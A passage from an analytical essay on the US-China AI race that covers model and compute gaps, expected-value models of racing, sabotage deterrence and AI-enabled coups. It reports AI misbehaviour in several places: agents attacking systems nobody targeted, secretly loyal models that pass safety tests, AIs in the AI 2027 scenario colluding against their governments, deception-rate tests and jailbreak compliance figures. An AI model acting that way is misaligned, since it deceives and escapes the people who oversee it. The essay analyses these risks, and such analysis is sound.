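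All the estimates in the table measure how long ago American models were as good as the Chinese model is now. Matching today's best American model could take longer. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months, or eight points on its index, since January. But according to Epoch AI, the frontier usually advances by about 14 points a year, and at that rate an advance of eight points takes about seven months.

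The tests also mainly cover models that companies have announced. Anthropic's employees could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. A country trying to gain a decisive lead would probably hide its best system for much longer.

### Why computing power gives a different answer

Chinese data centres are further behind than Chinese models, by years rather than months. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest. Cottier and Bye estimated how much power the buildings could draw from the cooling equipment in satellite images, and which chips were inside from Huawei's sales. They estimated that the site had the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7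 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) forecasts that a new building will raise the site's total to the equivalent of 104,000 H100s in late December, or about 9 percent of Colossus 2's current capacity.

According to Epoch AI's records, the world's largest site in August 2024 had the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s. Horinger reached that level in August 2026, which puts it roughly two years behind.

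The gap in chip production is wider still. Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei produces in 2026 to have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million it expects from Nvidia. But Chinese companies also use foreign chips. According to the Russian trade site ServerNews, they are renting the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad this year and could be renting 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Counting only domestic sites such as Horinger therefore understates the computing power Chinese developers can use.

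Two countries' models can be closer in quality than the countries are in computing power, because a follower needs fewer resources than the leader. It already knows which methods worked and can train on the answers of the leader's models. Tests of models also measure how well one copy performs, not how many copies a country can run. Astral Codex Ten puts America's total computing power at about ten times China's. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could put about ten times as many copies to work on research, hacking or engineering.

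This difference will matter more if AI takes over AI research, because the supply of chips will then limit how many AI researchers each country can run. One country's lead could look small when measured in months, just before the difference in computing power widens it.

### The same lead at different speeds

Suppose that two countries improve at the same rate and one is six months ahead. If capability doubles every D months, the leader's advantage is

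2^(6/D)

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

The middle row is close to the current pace of progress in programming. scaling01 reports that the length of software task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person, doubles about every four months. If the follower's model can handle an eight-hour task, the leader's can handle one of about 23 hours. That lead is commercially valuable, but it would not let a country overrule its rivals.

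If AI capability doubled every month, a country with a six-month lead would be 64 times more capable than its follower, but the follower would still reach the leader's present level in six months. The leader would have to turn its advantage into military power within that time, and weapons take time to test and build.

Aschenbrenner's own figures suggest how hard that would be. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which means research at least ten times faster than normal. At ten times the normal speed, a two-year lead amounts to 20 years of progress, the low end of his range for the lead in the Gulf War, and a six-month lead amounts to only five years. Getting 25 years of progress from six months would require research 50 times faster than normal.

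Progress may also speed up or slow down as AI improves. A simple model of this is

dC/dt = kC^p

where C is capability, k sets the initial speed, and p measures how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. If p is 1, capability doubles at a steady rate and the leader's advantage stays the same. If p is less than 1, the doublings slow down and the two countries become more and more alike. If p is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the leader's advantage keeps growing until something such as a shortage of chips stops it. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive requires either a p above 1 or very rapid steady doubling. The value of p for AI that does its own research is unknown. Epoch AI's index has risen in a roughly straight line since late 2024, which shows no runaway acceleration, but for most of that time people did most of the research.

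Unequal computing power could widen the gap further. Suppose the leader doubles its capability every month, and the follower starts from the same level six months later and improves at the same rate. A year after the leader started, it has improved 4,096-fold and the follower 64-fold, so the leader is 64 times as capable. If the follower has fewer chips and doubles only every two months, it has improved eightfold, and the leader is 512 times as capable.

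### What shortens a lead, and what lengthens it

Theft is the fastest way to catch up. Aschenbrenner thought security at American laboratories was so weak in 2024 that China could easily steal their key algorithms, some of which an insider could explain in an hour-long call. A country that stole a finished model would immediately erase the leader's head start, much as Soviet spies helped shorten the American nuclear monopoly. It would not get the leader's chips, though, and with a tenth of the computing power it could run only a tenth as many copies. It might make up some of the difference by taking fewer precautions.

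Followers can also learn from a model's answers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train competitors (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Anthropic blames unauthorised use of this method, called distillation, for Chinese companies' rapid progress (Seth, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, 2026). Anthropic has a commercial interest in saying so, but scaling01 also attributes some of the progress to distillation. The method works only on models that the follower can query, so a leader could block it by keeping its best system private.

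Open publication helps everyone who can use it. American papers and open-weight models helped Chinese developers catch up, and American companies can now study the Chinese models that anyone can download.

The leading country may also give up part of its lead to make its AI safer. Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years partly so that the United States could pause for perhaps six months. tilmanr and Schaeffer point out that the present gap doesn't show how fast China would catch up during a slowdown, because some of China's progress comes from American chips and models. If much of it does, an American slowdown would slow China too.

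Chip controls lengthen the American lead. Huawei's main constraint is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. If Huawei uses only Chinese-made memory, its output of computing power could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, according to Epoch AI. Even if it smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, the figure would be only about 11 percent. Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips and thought China might outbuild the United States, but so far China has had plenty of electricity and too few chips.

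The effect on models may soon be visible. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that the gap could reach nine months. But governments can relax controls. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

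### Defeating a country and changing its values

A country can win a war and leave its enemy's political system in place. The coalition that defeated Iraq's army in 1991 left Saddam Hussein in power, and he ruled for another 12 years. Aschenbrenner's own plan does not impose values either. Once an American victory was certain, the United States would offer not to interfere in China's affairs in return for limits on dangerous technology. He fears that a dictator with the same power would make no such offer.

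Victors who replace a government have had mixed results. American officials drafted Japan's constitution after the Second World War, and Japan has never amended it. But Japan had elected parliaments before the war, so the new system was not entirely foreign. In Afghanistan, the United States removed the Taliban in 2001 and supported a new government for 20 years, but the Taliban returned to power as American troops withdrew.

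Changing what people believe is harder still. Poland's Communist government controlled schools and newspapers for four decades, yet in 1989 the opposition won all but one of the seats open to it. A superintelligence might be far more persuasive than Communist newspapers were. With AI police, mass surveillance and the near-perfect lie detectors that Aschenbrenner expects, a conqueror could also enforce its values on people who never accepted them. Their descendants might come to believe in those values after growing up with no alternative, but the Polish case is a reason not to assume they would.

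A country can spread its values through exported AI products without building superintelligence first, because customers choose to use them. Drexel expects cheap Chinese models and surveillance systems to do this, especially in developing countries. The models' price advantage varies, however. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

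Drexel's own example of the internet shows that users can reject a product's values. American engineers designed the internet to resist central control, and China turned it into a tool of censorship and surveillance. Users can likewise change an open-weight model's values by retraining it. They have much less control over a model that runs only in its maker's data centres, because the maker can change its values or switch it off at any time. The closed models that American companies sell could therefore give their makers more lasting influence over foreign users than the open-weight models China gives away.

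## Does it matter whether the United States or China is first?

A country that became able to overrule all others would start with the institutions it already had, including any means its people have of removing a bad ruler. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, therefore thinks it is vital that democracies lead in AI. Some critics reply that a Chinese lead would be less bad than he fears, others that a small group could take over in either the United States or China, and others that an AI powerful enough to put a country in that position would escape everyone's control.

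### The case for democracies

Liberal institutions often produce bad policies, but they make bad policies easier to end. In Britain, opponents of the slave trade and later campaigners for women's votes began as small minorities, and they won partly because they could publish, organise and lobby Parliament. If some of today's common moral beliefs are also wrong, a society's ability to find this out may matter more than starting with slightly better beliefs. Someone who dislikes the current American government could therefore still want the United States to be first.

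AI raises the stakes because it could make repression permanent. Aschenbrenner warns in "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that authoritarians could use superintelligence to conquer the world and exert total control at home. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

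He proposes a coalition in which democracies share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny both to adversaries, coordinate safety rules and defend one another. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. Other countries could join once they met these standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually belong. Each member would keep authority over its own affairs rather than come under American rule, but countries that stayed outside would be at a growing disadvantage.

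Anthropic's *2028* (2026) adds that a close race is dangerous in itself, because companies would release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this lead would also improve the prospects for safety talks with China.

The company also doubts Chinese developers' precautions. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's refusals), compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are a good reason to worry about misuse, but they are weak evidence about whether either country could control a superintelligence.

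By September, Amodei had become more worried about how fast AI was improving. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of their models. He wrote that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He wants independent evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. But he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The United States can slow down and stay ahead only if its lead is long enough to give up part of it for safety.

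The argument from correction is strongest for people who live in the leading democracy, because everyone else would be subject to its power without a vote. A reply to Amodei, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, proposes judging countries by whether they are aggressive abroad rather than whether they are autocratic. The two tests can give different results, since the United States has fought far more foreign wars than China since 1990.

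### Objections from China

Chinese officials reject the premise that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. The commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay proof that the United States is pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry also objected. People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article from the state-run Global Times, attributes Amodei's proposed curbs to Anthropic's business interests and quotes an expert who calls his claims "groundless".

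Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Its commercial interest is a reason to check Amodei's claims carefully, but it doesn't show that they are false. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". If so, AI companies in both countries have a reason to describe AI that way.

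Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, made a more serious objection. Amodei accepts that pacing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, but he wants to restrict China's access to chips and widen the American lead. A government has little reason to help with a plan that would leave it further behind. Anthropic would answer that a large lead gives the United States leverage. The Cold War offers some evidence against this, because the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

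China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for respect for national sovereignty and equal rights to develop AI, and opposes dividing countries into ideological blocs. If China followed these principles while leading in AI, it would not make other countries adopt core socialist values, though it would leave every government free to repress its own people. But a country that is behind loses little by making such promises. Amodei's assurance that coalition members would keep their sovereignty is also hard to rely on, because the leading country's rulers could change their minds once nobody could stop them.

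### Would Chinese leadership be much worse?

Tomás B.'s post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (2025) started a long debate on the forum LessWrong about AI under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) and the US government (USG). Tomás B. asked what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system, and did not find it obvious which side to support.

One participant expected the Party to share AI's wealth more equally than the United States would, because most of the gains from American productivity over the past 50 years had gone to the very rich. Another, Jackson Wagner, replied that Xi Jinping's record was mixed. Xi has campaigned against poverty and inequality, but he has also overseen a police state in Xinjiang, the home region of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs.

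The June 2026 essay *China won't win the AI race* also doubts that the United States would share AI's wealth generously. It bases this on how the country, the world's largest economy for decades, distributes its wealth now, and concludes that American AI would probably help entrench an oligarchy. The essay still leans towards an American victory as perhaps the better of two bad options.

A utilitarian, who judges a future by the well-being in it, could expect average welfare under the Party to be fairly high. The Party might have less reason to police speech, since small drones could stop any violent revolt. A superintelligence might also plan the economy well enough to avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, the industrial campaign Mao began in 1958, which caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

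The same utilitarian could still expect such a future to lose most of its possible value. The best futures may depend on moral ideas that nobody has had yet, and a state with an official doctrine is poorly suited to discovering them. For example, if the future contains far more digital minds than people, and these minds can suffer, a society that kept its human citizens comfortable but never considered the digital minds could be terrible.

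This argument depends on whether the Party would liberalise. Entrenched authoritarian governments have rarely given up control just because they felt safe, and AI would make control easier to keep. Taiwan is the best counterexample. Its culture is largely Chinese, and its ruling party ended martial law in 1987 and allowed a direct presidential election in 1996, so neither Chinese culture nor one-party government makes liberalisation impossible. But Taiwan's rulers faced a growing opposition and depended on American support, while a regime with AI police and a decisive lead would face no such pressure.

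Even if the Party tolerated more protest, that would do little to protect people from its mistakes unless protest could change policy. The optimistic case for Chinese leadership is mostly that people would have freer daily lives, which is a separate benefit from having the power to remove a ruler.

Some reasons to prefer American development do not depend on either country's values. Erich Grunewald argued in Tomás B.'s thread that censorship would make the world less likely to learn of accidents and reckless decisions in a Chinese project. American courts, newspapers and voters might also restrain a government project before it finished. This argument is strong if the public knows about the project, but weaker if the project is secret.

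### A small group in either country

Particular people, not a whole country, would give a superintelligence its orders. In the same thread, a commenter called sanyer argued that whichever group controlled it would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. The checks and balances that make a country a democracy would then stop working.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and AI could remove that need in several ways:

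- A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey one person.
- Someone at an AI company secretly trains its systems to serve them. The systems pass their safety tests, the army adopts them, and they may pass on the hidden loyalty when they help build their successors.
- A few people have sole access to AI that is much better at strategy, hacking or weapons design than anyone else's.

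Replacing commanders with copies of one AI model can make an unlawful order more likely to succeed. Suppose the order needs ten commanders to obey, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. If ten copies of one AI model replace the commanders and all make the same decision, the order succeeds 80 percent of the time, even though the AI is as likely to refuse as any one commander was.

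Amodei has similar fears about democracies. He warns that power could be seized by surprise, perhaps by a government whose drone army obeys unlawful orders that trained professionals might refuse. He wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, possibly through a legal panel with an off switch, and he wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. He also doubts that AI can safely be left entirely to companies, and cites the East India Company, which took on some of the powers of a state. In an earlier essay he argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*.

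Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, auditing it for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most powerful systems. Training AI to refuse is difficult because an order to send troops to a vote-counting centre could be part of a coup or a defence against one, and the AI might know only what the person giving the order tells it.

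A race could make coups easier. A government in a hurry might merge the leading companies into one secret project, which would leave fewer people able to notice a plot. A participant in the discussion of *China won’t win the AI race* expects the American government to take over the laboratories as they approach superintelligence, much as it would have taken over a private company about to build the first atomic bomb.

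A coup would probably change less in China, where power is already concentrated in the Party's leadership, than in the United States. The possibility of a coup therefore narrows the difference between the countries, mainly by lowering the expected value of an American victory. It doesn't remove the difference, because plotters in the United States would at first face independent courts, a free press and elected opponents.

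### An AI that serves neither country

If nobody can control a superintelligence, its own aims matter more than the nationality of its developers. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, argued in *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024) that trying to beat China to AGI is against American security interests, whatever one's ethics or politics. He compares the contest to a suicide race, because both countries lose if either builds an AI that it can't control.

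*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) finds a tension in Amodei's position. Amodei treats AI as powerful enough to outweigh a rival's factories, energy and alliances, but also warns that it could escape human control. Bauschard asks why, if AI is that powerful, we should assume that the United States would still control it. One possible answer is that control is uncertain but possible. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-four chance of losing control could still care who leads if control succeeds.

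The agents that attacked other computer systems without being told to belonged to an American company, so American ownership doesn't guarantee control. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months of his essay, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

The Party may be more willing than the American government to stop a dangerous project. *China won't win the AI race* argues that a party preoccupied with keeping power would treat an independent superintelligence much as it would treat an invasion. It points out that China has slowed AI companies down by refusing Nvidia's H200 chips, even though Washington allowed their sale, and by publicising court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI.

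However, neither policy is good evidence about a rogue AI, because refusing foreign chips also helps Chinese chipmakers and protecting jobs helps prevent unrest. The essay also mentions Chernobyl, since officials in an authoritarian system may hide a problem to avoid blame. A worried engineer in China could tell the Party but would risk punishment for telling the public. Telling the Party would work only if the right official listened and understood the warning.

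Wagner thought that China had far fewer researchers working on the dangers of superintelligence. In reply, Mitchell Porter, another participant in Tomás B.'s thread, cited a May 2024 report in which Concordia AI found nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety and 11 main research groups. Chinese safety research is therefore not negligible, though the number of papers does not show whether developers use the results.

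Ideological requirements could make AI harder to control. One theory is that training a model to give false accounts of political events also teaches it to deceive, a skill it could later use against its developer. *China won’t win the AI race* looked for evidence of this and found none. In one comparison of open models, the Chinese model GLM-5 had a deception rate of 14.5 percent, while two OpenAI models had rates of 47 and 59 percent. In a game of hidden roles that tested how well older models could deceive, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o beat the Chinese models. These two tests covered only a few models, so the theory could still be right about more capable ones.

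### Is it worth racing?

Much of this disagreement is about how much extra risk a country should accept to be first. Suppose that a US-led future is worth 1, a Chinese-led one 0.6, and a future in which humans lose control 0. Suppose also that without a race, the United States has a 70 percent chance of being first, and whoever is first has a 20 percent chance of losing control. If the United States races, its chance of being first rises to 90 percent, but it takes fewer precautions and the risk of losing control rises to 30 percent.

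The expected value is

(1 − r) × [p + (1 − p) × v]

where r is the risk of losing control, p is the chance that the United States is first, and v is the value of a Chinese-led future.

- Without racing: 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.704
- With racing: 0.7 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.672

Racing is slightly worse. It would break even at a risk of 1 − 0.704 ÷ 0.96, or about 27 percent. A gain of 20 percentage points in the chance of winning justifies less than seven points of extra risk because a US-led future is worth only 0.4 more than a Chinese-led one, while losing control destroys the value of either.

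Other inputs can reverse the answer:

| Change to the example | Without racing | With racing | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.704 | 0.672 | 26.7% |
| Chinese-led future is worth 0 | 0.560 | 0.630 | 37.8% |
| Chinese-led future is worth 0.9 | 0.776 | 0.693 | 21.6% |
| US-led future is worth 0.85 | 0.620 | 0.578 | 24.8% |
| Racing raises the US chance only to 75% | 0.704 | 0.630 | 21.8% |
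| Racing lowers the risk to 15% | 0.704 | 0.816 | 26.7% |

The value of a Chinese-led future depends largely on how much it matters that people can correct mistakes later. At a 30 percent risk, racing is worthwhile only if that future's value is below about 0.41. Someone who thinks permanent one-party rule would destroy nearly all the future's value should therefore favour racing in this example. Someone who considers permanent dictatorship worse than losing control would give it a negative value. If that value were −1, racing would be worthwhile at any risk below 60 percent.

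The chance that China would liberalise affects the break-even risk only slightly. Suppose a Chinese-led future is worth 0.9 if the Party liberalises and 0.5 if it doesn't. A 25 percent chance of liberalisation gives the 0.6 in the example, and a break-even risk of 27 percent. The break-even risk falls to 25 percent if the chance of liberalisation is 50 percent, and rises to 28 percent if there is no chance.

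Doubts about American democracy have a similar effect. If a small group has a 25 percent chance of taking over after an American victory, and that outcome is worth 0.4, then a US-led future is worth 0.85. The break-even risk is again about 25 percent. Presidents can already reverse federal AI rules by executive order, but a coup would be far more serious because voters could not undo it.

The example also gives both countries the same risk of losing control, which may be wrong. If an American project had a 50 percent risk, its expected value would be 0.5. A Chinese project could match that only if its risk was about 17 percent or lower, because 0.6 × 0.83 is about 0.5. On these values, a Chinese victory would be preferable only if the Party's fear of losing power made China much more careful than the United States.

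The last row of the table is close to Anthropic's argument. If the United States used a large lead to test its systems more carefully, getting further ahead would reduce both the risk of losing control of them and the chance of a Chinese victory. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on safety could greatly reduce the danger. But whoever was ahead would have to stop and use that time while a rival was catching up. Amodei's call for a slowdown shows that at least one company's leader wants this, but not that a government would allow it.

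China's response could also cancel the benefit of racing. Suppose China races too, which lowers the American chance of being first back to 70 percent and raises the risk of losing control to 35 percent. The expected value by American standards is then 0.65 × 0.88, or 0.572, which is worse than if neither country had raced. Now suppose China's leaders value a Chinese-led future at 1 and a US-led one at 0.6. By their standards, racing too is worth 0.468, while letting the United States race alone is worth 0.448. They would have a reason to race even though both countries would be worse off than if neither had started.

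## Would rival national AI systems protect political diversity?

In the last example, the United States and China race because each fears living under the other's values. That fear would be weaker if neither could win. The old idea of a balance of power, applied to AI, suggests that political pluralism could survive without agreement on whose values are right, as long as several states had systems of similar strength.

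With rival national AI systems, no state could impose its values on everyone, because the others could resist. Mistakes would also stay local. If one government built a harmful view of family life into the AI that ran its courts and schools, people in other countries would escape it. People could also compare results across countries, as Germans did between 1949 and 1961, when about 2.7 million left East Germany for the West. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) similarly argues for many centres of authority. Under its proposal, societies would keep their own cultural values and learn from each other what works, while treaties would cover the dangers that threaten everyone.

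Suppose there are four equally large blocs, and each has an even chance of adopting a seriously mistaken doctrine. If their choices are independent, the chance that all four are wrong is about 6 percent, compared with 50 percent for a single world government. But on average, half the world's people would still live under a mistaken doctrine, just as they would with one government. Rivalry makes it likely that at least one bloc has a better system, but this helps people elsewhere only if they can see it and then either copy it or move there. Governments can prevent people from moving, as East Germany's did in 1961 by building a wall that stopped most departures.

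### Threatening to break a rival's AI

The argument depends on the balance lasting. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a reason to expect this, predicting that states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate them. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

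"Superintelligence Strategy" starts from the same premise as Aschenbrenner, that a superintelligence could let its owner overpower everyone else. A government that believed this would not wait for its rival to finish building one. It might sabotage the project in secret, then launch open cyberattacks on its data centres, then bomb them, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. A leader who expected these attacks would have less reason to race ahead. Hendrycks suggests that the trigger for intervening should be thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement, which the paper calls an "intelligence recursion". This form of deterrence, known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), would protect pluralism by keeping every state from building a superintelligence, at least for some years. In other versions of the argument, each side has one.

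*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains why the nuclear comparison may mislead. A state considering a nuclear first strike breaks even when the prize is worth

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the cost of trying. If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile for any prize above about 12. At a 10 percent chance, the prize would have to be worth 910. Secure retaliation therefore makes it safe to wait. The paper argues that an AI race has no equivalent, because a country that loses to an obedient AGI can no longer hit back.

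Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because the rival acts before the project is finished, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. That answers the formal objection, but MAIM then depends on whether sabotage comes in time and works.

Critics doubt that rival states would sabotage each other's AI projects, or that the threat of sabotage would stop those projects. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI improves in small steps, so its progress is harder to recognise than a missile launch, and that a government could hide or scatter its data centres. China might also hesitate to attack, because the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research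 organisation, add that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival wreck it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt advanced AI development, argues that sabotage only causes delay, since developers can go back to a saved copy of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about AI, the two sides often sabotaged each other continually, and both kept advancing.

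Sabotage that only delays a rival's AI is a poor way to prevent superintelligence, but it might be enough to preserve a balance between states. Hendrycks says the gap between a state and its rival endangers the state, and he counts stealing a model as a form of sabotage because theft closes the gap. If the leader is six months ahead and each attack delays it by three months, two attacks erase its lead. This works only if there is time for two attacks. One critic thinks an intelligence recursion could take days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years.

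Better security could also make the arrangement more dangerous. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that if AI projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Governments have ordinary reasons to protect data centres, such as theft and terrorism, so they could weaken the balance without meaning to.

### War, or a race to cut corners

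Rivals may fight because they disagree about who is stronger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could both expect to win. Tests already give different estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that data centres that train or run military AI will become plausible targets, as airfields and missile silos were in the Cold War. Countries with weak AI programmes may be the most desperate. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, for example, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

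Nuclear weapons could prevent a country with stronger AI from imposing its values on a rival. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If he is right, a country that fell behind in AI could still refuse to adopt its rival's values, and it would have less reason to attack first. But its leaders would have to believe during a crisis that their nuclear forces were protected.

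The effect on safety is harder to avoid because the balance itself causes it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to pause or race. They are most tempted to cut corners on safety when they are evenly matched, which is also when neither can impose its values on the other. This is partly why Anthropic wants a large American lead instead. In the same model, however, both states choose to pause if the winner's advantage is small enough or the danger of catastrophe is great enough. In other cases, both would prefer a joint pause but don't trust each other to keep to it.

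China's intentions therefore matter a great deal. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, while Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, saw no sign in July that Beijing wanted to slow down. Both can be true, since a government can push hard for useful AI without trying to be the first to build superintelligence, though an American government that feared losing might not notice the difference.

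### Diversity between countries and freedom within them

A balance between states can preserve different political systems without letting anyone choose between them. The table shows four ways a world of two blocs could turn out.

| Bloc A | Bloc B | Do the blocs' values differ? | Can people change them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | Elected government with different laws | Yes | Yes, in both |
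| Elected government | Permanent one-party rule | Yes | Only in A |
| Permanent one-party rule | Permanent rule by a rival party | Yes | No |
| Permanent one-party rule | Permanent rule by a party with the same doctrine | No | No |

The first three worlds all have political diversity between countries, and the balance-of-power argument gives no reason to prefer one of them over the others. In the third, each ruling party is safe from the other, and AI police protect it from its own people.

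Rivalry can still loosen a regime's control at home. Rulers who must keep up with a competitor may need inventive scientists and honest economic data, and both are hard to get where people are afraid to speak. Soviet leaders began their reforms in the 1980s partly because their economy was falling behind. That pressure would weaken if AI did the inventing and collected the data. But rivalry can also give rulers an excuse to silence critics by calling them agents of a hostile superpower.

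If AI removes the internal causes of a regime's fall, the main remaining threat to a bad regime is foreign. A perfectly stable balance of power between countries would remove that threat too. Deterrence protects tyrannies as well as free countries from foreign attack, so the better it works, the longer each government could last.

### A bargain between the machines

Rivals could also stop competing and agree to protect each other. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes how superintelligent AIs might do this. In both of its endings, an American and a Chinese system negotiate a treaty and design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it.

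In one ending, Consensus-1 must enforce the treaty despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it. Both countries replace their computer chips with ones that can run only AIs that comply with the treaty, and each checks that the other is doing the same. They switch gradually so that neither has to trust the other. If a country changed its mind when 30 percent of its chips were new, it would have to fight that 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's.

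Neither ending of AI 2027 preserves both regimes. In the race ending, the American project's oversight committee votes six to four to keep using an AI that may be working against its makers, partly because China is only two months behind. A public treaty promises that both countries will flourish, but the real deal is between the American and Chinese AIs, which serve neither country. Consensus-1, the AI they design together, "has no rival" and kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the American AI is loyal to a small committee, and the Chinese AI secretly betrays its government in return for a share of space. The public treaty hides this deal. AI systems then help protesters overthrow the Communist Party, and most countries join a world government under obvious American control.

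The decoy gives both governments nearly everything they want, so it shows what a real bargain might look like. Two governments whose AIs did obey them could sincerely sign such a treaty, promising never to interfere in each other's politics, and this could make both regimes permanent. The treaty would also bind the democracy, because an American president elected later on a promise to help Chinese dissidents could not order Consensus-1 to allow that help.

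The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 worked in a similar way. It let most princes in the Holy Roman Empire choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for their territories. Subjects who disagreed could move away, but Calvinists had no legal protection. The treaty preserved two faiths but gave most people no say in which one they lived under. It broke down after 63 years, in the Thirty Years' War, partly because nobody could enforce it or adapt it to the spread of Calvinism. Having an AI enforce such a treaty would solve the enforcement problem, but the treaty might well still fail to adapt to new beliefs.

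All of this assumes that AIs can make binding promises, which AI 2027 treats as impossible today but easy once developers know how to align a superintelligence. AI 2027 is a detailed story and doesn't show that such a bargain is likely, but it does show that having two systems doesn't guarantee that there will be two for long.

### Russia, Europe, India and the Gulf

Other governments want models that reflect their own values or languages. Lowy Institute's *United States, China or Russia* reports that authoritarian governments say their societies should not have to accept Western values embedded in AI. Vladimir Putin made this case at a Moscow conference in November 2023, calling a foreign monopoly on AI unacceptable and complaining that some Western systems ignore or "cancel" Russian culture. Two years later he described domestic language models as a matter of sovereignty over values as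 well as technology. A 2022 presidential decree lists Russia's official "traditional values", which include patriotism, service to the Fatherland, strong families and the priority of the spiritual over the material. Like China's twelve values, these give developers little idea of what a model may say.

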